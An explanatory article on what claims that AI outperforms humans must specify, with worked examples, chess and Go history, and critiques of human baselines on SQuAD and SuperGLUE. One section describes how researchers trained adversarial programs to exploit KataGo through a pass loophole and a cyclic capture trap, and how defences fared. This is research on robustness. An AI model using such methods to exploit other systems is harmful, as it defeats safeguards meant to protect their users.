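# Claims that AI outperforms humans: which people, which tasks, and on what evidence

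## What a claim that AI beats humans has to specify

Claims that artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms humans compare the results of a computer system with the results of some group of people on some piece of work. Researchers have made such claims about board games, reading tests, professional examinations, medical diagnosis and mathematics. The heads of AI companies also make them about human cognitive ability as a whole. Many of the claims resemble one of these sentences, which sound alike and differ a good deal in meaning:

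- AI beats most people at this task.
- AI beats most people at most tasks.
- AI beats the best person at every task.

A pocket calculator is enough to make the claim that a machine outperforms people at one task true, if the task is long division. The claim that AI outperforms most people at most tasks needs much more evidence, covering many kinds of work and how human ability varies in each. The claim that AI outperforms the best person at every task is false if even one person does one thing better.

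A per-task claim compares a system with a stated group of people on a single named task. A most-humans claim puts the system above more than half of the group, and an any-human claim puts it above every member, including the best. Speakers easily switch between these claims in public. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost everything" and, at some later point, systems that would surpass every person at every task, as Windows Central reported. A year later, in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI "more capable than everyone" might be one or two years away. The next month, in a speech in New Delhi, Amodei predicted that models would surpass "most humans for most things" in "a small number of years", according to NDTV. Amodei may well have had the same future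 in mind each time, but the New Delhi forecast could come true while the one in the essay failed, and evidence that AI surpasses most humans would not show that it surpasses everyone.

### The people, the tasks, the measure and the conditions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. A claim also has to specify the measure, since a system can be ahead on one measure and behind on another.

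A claim that AI beats humans has to specify the comparison group. Aguilera Briones points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert in the field and the whole human population set different thresholds. The gaps between them can be enormous. Hardly anyone reads Hungarian, so a poor program for translating Hungarian poetry beats nearly all of humanity but may still lose to every professional translator. For any specialised skill, "most people" is therefore a low bar, and the interesting comparison is with people who have the skill.

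The comparison group is often whoever was easy to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers, and note that psychology has long struggled with samples drawn mainly from rich, educated, Western populations. They also cite a comparison with a much more demanding group, experts answering questions in their own field. On GPQA Diamond, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) made of doctoral-level science questions, these experts average about 70%, and leading models had reached 85 to 88%. That is good evidence that the models beat the average expert on those questions, but it doesn't show whether they beat the best one.

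The choice of tasks matters as much, and whoever makes the claim usually chooses them. Aguilera Briones regards this as the main weakness of definitions that rest on performance alone, because a claimant can widen or narrow the set of tasks after seeing the results. The word "most" is also a problem because tasks have no natural units. Someone who counts "office work" as one task and someone who divides it into forty will disagree about what share of tasks a system has mastered, even if they agree about everything the system can do.

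Accuracy is the usual measure, and the main alternatives are speed, cost and reliability. A system that drafts a contract slightly worse than a lawyer does, but in ten seconds and for a few cents, loses on accuracy and wins on speed and cost. Reliability can be much lower than average accuracy. A person who knows the answer to a question will usually get it right ten times in a row, but a system with a 90% chance of getting it right on each independent try has only about a 35% chance of doing so.

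Test conditions include the time allowed, the tools available and the number of attempts, and they affect human scores as well as AI scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a set of visual puzzles, lists the participant pool, participants' motivation, time limits and the interface as sources of variation. Proposals for better reporting have started to require such details. Under the checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a developer who uses human performance as a reference should state which humans took part, under which conditions, how the developer made the human and AI results comparable, and what limitations remain.

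### Two readings of "any human"

The word "any" is ambiguous. "Can this program beat any human at chess?" could mean "Can it beat at least one person?", even a beginner, or "Can it beat everyone?" English speakers tend to mean "some human" in questions and after "if", and "every human" after a comparison such as "better than any human", but they are not consistent, and headlines are the least consistent. In the strict sense, an any-human claim means that the AI beats every person, including the best.

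Tasks raise the same problem. Many popular definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, refer to human performance on "any" or "most" cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, ruled out "most" when he asked for "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" exhibit and added "and I mean all" (Fortune, 2026).

### Five specialists and one all-rounder

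Even when the people, tasks, measure and conditions are fixed, one set of results can support headlines that seem to contradict each other. For example, five people might each specialize in a different one of five tasks, scoring 95 out of 100 at their specialty and 50 at each of the other four. An AI system might score 80 at all five.

At every task the AI beats four of the five people but loses to the best one by 15 points. Each person loses to the AI at four of the five tasks and averages (95 + 4 × 50) / 5 = 59, compared with the AI's average of 80. So "AI outperforms every person tested" and "humans still lead at every task" are both fair descriptions, the first of the average scores and the second of the top scores.

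Which description matters depends on what someone wants to do. Going by the scores alone, an employer who can hire only one worker for all five tasks should choose the AI, while an employer who can hire all five people and give each task to the right person should choose the people. In much of the argument over whether AI has "passed" humans, one side is similarly comparing AI with a single person and the other with a well-organised staff.

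The example also shows that a tester can easily reverse a result without changing any individual score. The AI is ahead of the average human score of 59 if the tester grades all five people on everything, but behind the average of 95 if each specialist is graded only on their specialty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, says developers should disclose important differences between the human and AI tests, for instance that the humans were graded only on questions that matched their expertise.

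### Why the order of the words matters

"At most tasks, the AI beats most people" and "most people lose to the AI at most tasks" have different meanings, as an example with another group of five people, A to E, shows.

| Task | People the AI beats |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | B, C, D |
| 4 | nobody |
| 5 | nobody |

The AI beats three of the five people at each of tasks 1, 2 and 3, so at most of the tasks it beats most of the people. But A, B, C and D each lose at only two tasks, and E loses at one. No one loses at most of the tasks, because the AI beats a different group of three each time.

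The AI has won only 9 of the 25 pairings of a person with a task. With large numbers of people and tasks, an AI can beat most people at most tasks while winning just over a quarter of the pairings and losing or drawing the rest, because it only has to beat slightly more than half of the people at slightly more than half of the tasks.

The reverse implication also fails. If the people and tasks in the table are swapped, three people lose to the AI at three tasks each and the other two lose at none. Most people then lose to the AI at most tasks, but the AI beats no more than two of the five people at any single task.

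Voting theorists know a close relative of this as Anscombe's paradox, after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) defines it as the case in which more than half of the voters disagree with the majority's choice on more than half of the topics. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three issues. Three voters each support a different issue, and the other two support all three. Every issue passes with three votes out of five, yet three of the five voters disagree with the outcome on two of the three issues. If supporting an issue stands for losing to the AI at a task, then the AI beats most people at every task, yet most people do not lose to it at most tasks.

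Constantinescu and Wattenhofer cite a "Rule of 3/4", due to Wagner, under which the paradox cannot arise if the majorities average at least three quarters. If the AI beats an average of at least 75% of the people across the tasks, then it loses at most a quarter of all pairings of a person with a task. For more than half of the people to beat it at more than half of the tasks, it would have to lose more than a quarter. An average of 75% therefore guarantees that at least half of the people lose to the AI at half of the tasks or more, which a bare majority at each task does not guarantee. This is one good reason to publish the share of people beaten at each task, and not only that it was a majority.

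The table sets out the main forms and whether each holds in the two worked examples.

| Claim | Five specialists | Persons A to E |
|---|---|---|
| At every task, the AI beats every person | False | False |
| At most tasks, the AI beats every person | False | False |
| Every person loses to the AI at most tasks | True | False |
| The same majority of people loses to the AI at every task | False | False |
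| At every task, the AI beats most people | True | False |
| At most tasks, the AI beats most people | True | True |
| Most people lose to the AI at most tasks | True | False |

If an AI beats every person at every task, every other claim in the table is true. Beating the best person at each task amounts to the same thing, since whoever beats the best beats the rest. If the AI beats every person at most tasks, then every person loses at most tasks, and so do most people. It also means that at most tasks the AI beats most people. If the same majority of people loses at every task, then at every task the AI beats most people, and both "most, most" claims are true.

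An AI can beat most people at every task even if most people don't lose to it at most tasks, as the voting example shows. And even if every person loses to the AI at most tasks, the AI may not beat most people at most tasks. Swapping the people and tasks in the voting example gives a case with three people and five tasks. All three people lose at two of the tasks, and each loses at a different one of the other three. Each person therefore loses at three of the five tasks, but the AI beats most people at only two.

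Averages can give a different result again, because they reflect how much the AI wins or loses by. Suppose an AI scores 100 at two tasks and 40 at three, and everyone else scores 50 at all five. The AI has the higher average, 64 against 50, but loses to everyone at most tasks. The choice of units matters again here too. If someone divides task 4 in the example of persons A to E into three smaller tasks, and the AI beats nobody at any of them, it beats most people at three tasks out of seven, and the claim about "most tasks" is no longer true.

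### Mean, median, percentile and maximum

Most published comparisons set an AI system's score against a single human baseline. That baseline may be a mean, a median or a maximum, and each supports a different claim.

A few extreme scores can pull the mean a long way. If nine people score 80 and one scores 10, the mean is 73, so an AI that scores 75 is above the human average but has beaten only one person out of ten. If nine people score 40 and one scores 100, the mean is 46, so an AI that scores 45 is below the average but has beaten nine out of ten. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers may report the mean without special justification. That is a reasonable convention, but a mean alone cannot establish that an AI beats most humans.

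The median is the natural baseline for a claim that AI beats humans, because half of the comparison group scores above it and half below. A percentile generalises this by giving the share of the group that scores below a given result, so a system at the 90th percentile has beaten 90% of the group. The figure is meaningful only for that group. The same answers might earn the 90th percentile among the general public and the 20th among professionals.

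Romero and colleagues propose tying all such figures to one group, the world population. On their scale, the difficulty of a question is −log_B(p), where p is the share of all living people who would answer it correctly and B is a base they estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer has level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer has level 2. The scale would show where a model exceeds typical people but falls short of the most able, which a single average does not show. Using this scale, they found that current AI ranks higher relative to humans in knowledge than in the other abilities they examined.

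Nobody has tested a random sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues start from groups who did take tests, such as the schoolchildren in the international PISA and TIMSS studies, and ask a language model to adjust each success rate for age, schooling, language and other factors. They checked the method by using subgroups' results to predict those of whole samples, and report low errors for the best version. No comparable check exists for the whole world, so the world figures are best treated as estimates.

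The maximum, the score of the best person tested, is the baseline that an any-human claim needs. It has an awkward property: it depends on how many people took the test. The more people a tester recruits, the better the best of them is likely to be. Where scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), statisticians can calculate by how much. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value*, give a compact formula for the expected best of n people, in standard deviations above the mean:

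(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If scores are normally distributed, the best of 10 people is expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.53875 for a sample of ten. The expected top score keeps rising as the group grows, but more and more slowly. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares methods for this problem, gives about 6.4 standard deviations for ten billion people, somewhat more than are now alive.

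The claim that an AI beat the best person tested is weaker than the claim that it beats anyone, and much weaker when the sample is small. On a test with normally distributed scores, a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the expected best score is about 75 among ten people, 85 among a hundred and 92 among a thousand. An AI that scored 80 would do better than roughly 97.7% of the population. It would outscore everyone in a random sample of ten about 79% of the time, everyone in a sample of a hundred about 10% of the time, and everyone in a sample of a thousand about one time in ten billion.

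These figures are only a guide. Real scores seldom follow the bell curve at the extremes, and on a test marked out of 100, the calculation would give the best of ten billion people a score of 124. Once someone has scored full marks on a test, it cannot show that a machine beats every human, because the machine can at best draw. Recruitment also matters, because ten leading specialists may include the best person in the world, whereas ten thousand passers-by almost certainly will not. Luck, by contrast, inflates the top score from a single sitting, so the same person would probably do a little worse the next time.

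Publishing the best of a hundred runs raises an AI system's score for the same reason that the best of a hundred people outscores the best of ten. In a fair comparison, both sides get the same number of attempts, or the report states the difference.

### Pooled human scores

The best person at one task is usually not the best at another. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* discusses the general result that when two abilities are correlated, but not perfectly, the chance that the same person is best at both shrinks towards zero as the group grows. "The best person at every task" is therefore rarely one person, but a group made up of the best person at each task.

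A pooled human score makes this explicit by taking the best human result on each item. The five specialists have a pooled score of 95, although none of them averages more than 59. Pooling by individual question can raise the score even faster. If ten people each know the answers to half the questions on a test, independently of one another, together they will know the answers to 99.9% of the questions. In reality, questions that are hard for one person tend to be hard for others, so the gain is smaller, but it can still be large. Testers have used versions of this method with ARC-AGI puzzles and the hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath.

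A system whose total exceeds the pooled score has beaten every individual in the sample. A system can also fall short of the pooled score and still beat every individual comfortably, as the AI with its 80s does on average. Testers can use a pooled score to find out whether a question is within human reach. That score is a severe standard for one system working alone, unless the tester also pools the results of several systems or runs.

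Another kind of group baseline combines people's answers into one. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recent studies define "superforecaster level" by the aggregated predictions of many expert forecasters, although the term suggests a gifted individual. In a contest run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, an ensemble of the top AI systems from earlier rounds faced groups of about ten experts on around a hundred questions, so both sides were groups. Unlike a pooled score, which takes the best forecast on each question once the answers are known, an aggregate is something forecasters can produce beforehand.

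Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, gave separate forecasts for the individual and the group in a conversation at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum published. He thought that AI "smarter than any human" might exist by the end of that year, or the next at the latest, and put AI smarter than "all of humanity collectively" at about 2030 or 2031. The later forecast goes beyond even a pooled score of everybody's best separate answers, because people who work together also divide up problems, correct each other and build on each other's results.

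## Chess and Go: beating the best player at one game

Chess and Go, two-player board games with no luck, are the clearest setting for claims that AI can beat any human. Both have champions and rating lists, so there is little doubt about who the strongest players are, and anyone who believes a machine can beat them can arrange a match. The rules define both the task and how to measure success. However, "the best player" can be ambiguous because the champion and the top-rated player may be different people. In December 2026, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov were playing for the world chess title while Magnus Carlsen led the rating list, according to Sportal.bg's Bulgarian news report *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна*.

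### The matches against champions

IBM built the supercomputer Deep Blue to play chess. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat it 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996. IBM upgraded the machine, and in May 1997 it won a six-game rematch in New York 3½–2½, at tournament time limits. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves.

In 1997 Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against a reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the result was weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Two exactly equal players who draw half their games each have about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Critics also disputed whether the conditions had favoured the machine. In 2002 Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz, winning two games by playing quietly for long-term advantages that the program's search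 did not detect. Computers then won matches decisively in 2005 and in 2006, when a program on an ordinary desktop computer beat Kramnik in the last major match of its kind. By about 2007 it was fairly safe to claim that computers beat everyone at chess, though the claim had been premature in 1997.

The change was quicker in Go. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great players of the era, 4–1 in 2016. They played on even terms (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), and each side had two hours followed by three periods of 60 seconds (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo the following year.

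### How large the gap is now

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and about 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. In December 2026 Carlsen was rated 2804, 12 points above Fabiano Caruana in second place, so his expected score against Caruana was 0.517.

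CCRL (2026), a group that plays chess programs against each other, put Stockfish 17.1 at the top of its May blitz list with a rating of 3792, which is 988 points above Carlsen's. Since 10^(−988/400) is about 0.0034, the engine's expected score against Carlsen is 1/1.0034, or about 0.997 per game. Carlsen could expect about one point from 296 games, for instance two draws and 294 losses. The argument that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards rests on figures like this.

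That calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because Carlsen's 2804 rating comes from games against people and Stockfish's 3792 comes from games against other programs. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would leave predictions for games between engines unchanged but alter every prediction for games between engines and people. Only games between people and engines can show how the two scales line up, and there have been few serious ones since 2006. The result also depends on which rating list is used. CCRL (2025) rated the same version of Stockfish at 4081 in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting position of the pieces. With that rating, Carlsen would need about 1,560 games to score one point.

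Connecting the pools through other programs can give imprecise results. Wang and colleagues estimated how a version of AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, would rank among human Go players. Their ratings ranged from 3,174, around 300th in the world, to 3,813, just below the top human's 3,845, depending on which older program they used as the link and how strong they assumed it was.

Go has a better way to measure the gap, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and won 2–1. Two stones are worth about 18 points, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost the first game and won the others by 4.5 and 11.5 points. The time limits also favoured him. He had five hours a game and then 30 seconds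 a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

Some analysts had thought that even six handicap stones might be necessary, so the gap looks smaller than many people believed. But Shin said beforehand that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game", and afterwards, The Korea Times reported, he would not promise to beat KataGo consistently even with two stones. Three games are too few to show whether he could.

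### A weak player that beats KataGo

Shin needed a head start to beat KataGo. A few years earlier, a much weaker player had beaten it while giving it nine stones.

The method came from Wang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether a program that is superhuman on average is also hard to exploit. KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. The researchers estimate that a few hundred visits are enough to make KataGo stronger than any human.

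Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's network started with random weights, and it learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's network, but it could not see that network's weights. It practised first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

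The first adversary got KataGo to pass when the scoring rules for computer Go gave the adversary the win, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers closed this loophole with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a second adversary, which exploits a weakness in how KataGo plays. It gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then it surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

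This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is bad at Go. Amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Elo ratings can't represent this circle, because the formula ranks all players on a single scale. A rating far above the champion's summarizes results against the usual opponents and is little help in predicting results against an unusual one.

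People can also use the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on the online Go server KGS, and also won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have since used the attack against several other top programs.

### The defences

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using cyclic positions to start a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved network.

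Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. They attacked later KataGo networks, which had trained on cyclic positions for longer. For nine rounds, they also trained KataGo against an adversary and then trained the adversary against the new KataGo. They replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer to test whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three defences. The first three rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

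| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
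| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different adversary, and the later ones had more training, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean that the defence made KataGo worse. The defences made attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Pelrine could still beat the December 2023 network by hand, though one of the attacks took more than 20 attempts. Another, which gets KataGo to give away two stones, worked for Pelrine only when KataGo had almost no search.

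The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo has kept training since, so the win rates can't be assumed to hold for the program that Shin played. That match doesn't test the defences either, because press accounts say Shin won with a long memorised opening, careful defence of the lead and one well-timed fight, not with a cyclic trap. The weakness probably remains, given how each earlier repair turned out, but this is a guess until someone attacks a current network.

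### Beating everyone and being unbeatable

The any-human claim can mean two things. In ordinary play on even terms, top Go programs beat every person, and Shin's remarks suggest that the best players accept this. The stronger claim, that nobody can beat the program even after looking for a weakness, was false of every version that Pelrine beat. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* reserves the word "superhuman" for the stronger claim. Wang and colleagues agree with the post about the game results, but they call KataGo superhuman in the paper that shows how to beat it.

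The contest is arguably unfair, because KataGo plays the same way every time and the adversary could practise against it without limit. A human champion who never learned from a loss and let opponents practise against an exact copy would presumably have exploitable habits too.

A human champion may also have weaknesses, but probably not ones that a club player would spot at once. Tseng and colleagues propose a test they call human robustness. A program fails it if, at some moments, a person of ordinary skill could take over and reliably get a substantially better result without the benefit of hindsight. All the defended programs failed. Amateurs can defend against the cyclic attack practically every time by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

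The distinction matters more when someone is trying to cause a failure. A commenter in the forum thread *At what point is Ai judged to have “superhuman performance”* argues that a system that wins 95% of the time may be fine if it loses the other 5% by chance, but is in trouble if an opponent can cause those losses. An average win rate is a reasonable guide for someone who wants a practice partner, but a poor one for someone whose system will face people with a reason to defeat it.

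### Why the champion's defeat did not settle the larger question

Deep Blue beat the best chess player in the world and could do nothing else. Its victory supported a strong claim about that one task, but no number of chess games could show how it would do at translation or medicine. Many people had treated chess as a test of thinking. That was reasonable while only people played it, because a person who learns to play well also has memory, planning, language and many other abilities. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play chess well without the rest of these abilities.

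The standard reply is that critics change the test once a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* notes that chess, once a proxy for thinking, lost importance in the debate after 1997. It cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever machines gain an ability that had seemed uniquely human, and dismiss that ability as mechanical. The article traces the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the same habit. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's win, and it caught on in the 2000s as a name for competence across many domains.

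The complaint that critics change the test once a machine passes it is fair to some critics and not to others. Dropping a test after a narrow machine passes it may be a correction, since the result is evidence that the test measured less than people had assumed. It becomes an evasion when the critic does this after every success and never names a result that would be enough. You can tell the two apart by reading what the critic wrote before the match. A critic who asked all along for competence at many different tasks has kept the same standard, but one who said in 1990 that champion-level chess would require general intelligence, and in 1998 that chess is only calculation, has changed it and should say why.

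## Language-understanding tests: what stood behind the human score

Between 2018 and 2021, AI systems surpassed the human scores on the best-known tests of reading and language understanding. Unlike Deep Blue's match against a known opponent, these tests compared AI with a human score on a leaderboard. That score usually came from crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire online for small tasks. It depended heavily on how many crowdworkers took part, what they had to do, and how the researchers calculated it from their answers.

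### SQuAD and the headlines of January 2018

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading comprehension. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles. For each question, the reader has to find the stretch of text in the article that answers it.

To get a human score, the researchers asked other crowdworkers to select the shortest stretch of text that answered each test question, recommended a speed of five questions every two minutes, and paid $9 an hour. Each question ended up with at least three answers. The researchers treated one as the human attempt and the rest as the answer key, so the human score measured how well one crowdworker agreed with a few others.

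SQuAD has two measures. Exact match gives a point only if the answer has the same words as the key. F1 gives partial credit, equal to the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that are in the key and the share of the key's words that are in the answer. If the key is "19 October 1512", the answer "October 1512" gets 0 for exact match and 0.8 for F1. On version 1.1, the one that made the news, humans scored 82.3% on exact match and 91.2 on F1. Their inexact answers therefore earned about half credit on average, and many probably reflected disagreement about where an answer should begin or end.

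In January 2018, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 82.44 for exact match and one from Microsoft scored 82.650, against a human score of 82.304. Alibaba's own news site ran the story as *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) described a quiz of more than 100,000 questions, but most of those are training material, and the test has 9,533. Alibaba's model led by 13 questions and Microsoft's by 33. A score of about 82% on that many questions has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points, so both leads could easily be luck. Humans stayed ahead on F1 until September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

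The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2018) rejected the claim that computers were getting better than humans at reading. It quoted the test's creator as saying that "even elementary school reading comprehensions are harder".

In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang acknowledged that the human score on the first test was probably too low because it rested on one person's answers. For SQuAD 2.0 they added 53,775 questions that seem to have an answer in the article but don't. Crowdworkers had about a minute per question and earned $10.50 an hour. The researchers collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer as the human one. Humans scored an F1 of 89.5 and the best model 66.3. The human lead lasted ten months, and by 2020 the best models had reached 93.01 on SQuAD 2.0 and 95.38 on the older version.

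### SuperGLUE

In mid-2019 the best model also scored higher than the human estimate on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, by 88.4 to 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder collection of eight tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do and models at the time could not. The researchers tested candidate tasks on people and on BERT, then a leading model, and dropped those where people had too small a lead or none. On one rejected task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, BERT scored 91.9% and crowdworkers 84%. People began with a lead of nearly 20 points on SuperGLUE partly because of this selection, so the lead was weak evidence that they were better at language tasks in general.

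Four of the human scores for SuperGLUE's eight tasks came from earlier papers. For the other four, the SuperGLUE team hired crowdworkers at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples and checked their answers against the key. Only those who completed at least five examples and scored at or above the median could go on to label the test examples. Five of these workers labelled each test example, and the majority answer counted. The human average over all eight tasks was 89.8.

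Two models, Google's T5 + Meena and Microsoft's DeBERTa, had passed that score by early January 2021, as VentureBeat reported in *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Microsoft announced that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance". The model's paper, *DeBERTa*, gives scores of 89.9 for a single model and 90.3 for an ensemble, which are 0.1 and 0.5 points above the human score. The human score on BoolQ, one of the eight tasks, is based on 100 questions and has a standard error of about 3 points. An error of that size on BoolQ alone would move the overall average by about 0.4 points, four times the single model's lead.

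Later models did better. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (natural language understanding), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) traced how each human score was produced and compared it with the scores of the five leading systems. Scores in the table are accuracy or F1, depending on the task.

| Task | Items people labelled | Whose answers | Pay per hour | Human score | Best model |
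|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 100 of 3,245 | Majority of 5 | $23.75 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB: how sure a speaker is of a statement | 100 of 250 | Majority of 5 | $23.75 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| COPA: the likelier cause or effect | 100 of 500 | Majority of 5 | $23.75 | 100 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC: questions with several right answers | All 166 | Majority of 4 | Not stated | 81.8 | 89.6 |
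| ReCoRD: a missing name in a news story | All 10,000 | 2,257 crowdworkers | $3.60 | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE: whether one text implies another | 500 of 3,000 | Majority of 5 | $17 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 300 of 1,400 | Average of 4 scores | Not stated | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | All 146 | Majority of 5 | $23.75 | 100 | 98.6 |

The last column pools the five systems by taking the best result on each task from any of them. Even so, people still led on three of the eight tasks. The leading systems had also been trained specifically on examples of the task (9,427 for BoolQ). ChatGPT, without such training, scored below humans on both BoolQ (86.8) and COPA (58.0).

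### Faults in the comparison

Declerck and colleagues conclude that these results do not support claims of superhuman performance. Their objections differ in strength.

The fault they call most glaring is that people and models mostly answered different questions. Models answered every question in each test, while people answered only 3% of those in BoolQ. A random sample of 100 questions is as likely to be too easy as too hard, so this fault makes the human score imprecise but does not by itself favour the models.

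Errors in the answer key are more serious. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key gives "true" as the answer to whether washing your hair with it is bad. A MultiRC passage gives an art collector's age at death as 81, but the key marks "80 years old" as correct and "81" as wrong. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the questions labelled unanswerable in SQuAD 2.0 and found that 7 had answers. In Copenhagen, 25 people at a language technology conference judged six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the key on three. Those three are also among the problem cases that Declerck and colleagues picked out by hand, so the vote confirms that bad items exist but is little evidence of how common they are.

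Random errors in an answer key lower everyone's score, but models may learn the key's errors, or at least the habits of the people who wrote it. In the CB data, the answer is usually "true" if the statement appears word for word in the text, and "false" if something like "I don't think" comes before it. A model can learn this pattern from training examples, whereas a careful human reader will sometimes reject it. Declerck and colleagues cite studies in which BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below on test items designed to make such cues misleading.

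Nangia and Bowman (2019) found in *Human vs. Muppet* that on GLUE items where all five annotators agreed, the human lead over models grew by more than 3 points on average. This is partly circular, since people are bound to do well on questions that people agree about. It is more telling that on some tasks the models scored lower on these items than on the full test, which also included items the annotators disagreed about.

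The human scores are also calculated in different ways. WiC uses the average of four people's scores, most other tasks use a majority vote, and SQuAD 1.1 compares one person's answers with the others'. The choice of method can change the human score by more than the gap between people and models. For example, five people who are each right 80% of the time would score 80% by averaging but 94% by majority vote, if they made their mistakes independently. The difference would be smaller in practice because people make some of the same mistakes.

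Finally, the papers often omit who the annotators were, how many took part and what instructions they had. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay explains some poor human scores, such as the one on ReCoRD, where annotators earned $3.60 an hour. That is plausible, but they did not test it by paying anyone more. Even the number of test examples can be uncertain. Wang and colleagues list 300 for RTE, although people labelled 500.

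None of this shows that people would win a fair contest. Declerck and colleagues acknowledge that, without results from a proper comparison, they cannot claim that humans are still better than the systems either.

### When the model is better than the answer key

A faulty answer key can also hide a model's superiority. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, while a person who makes all the same mistakes as the key's writers scores 100%.

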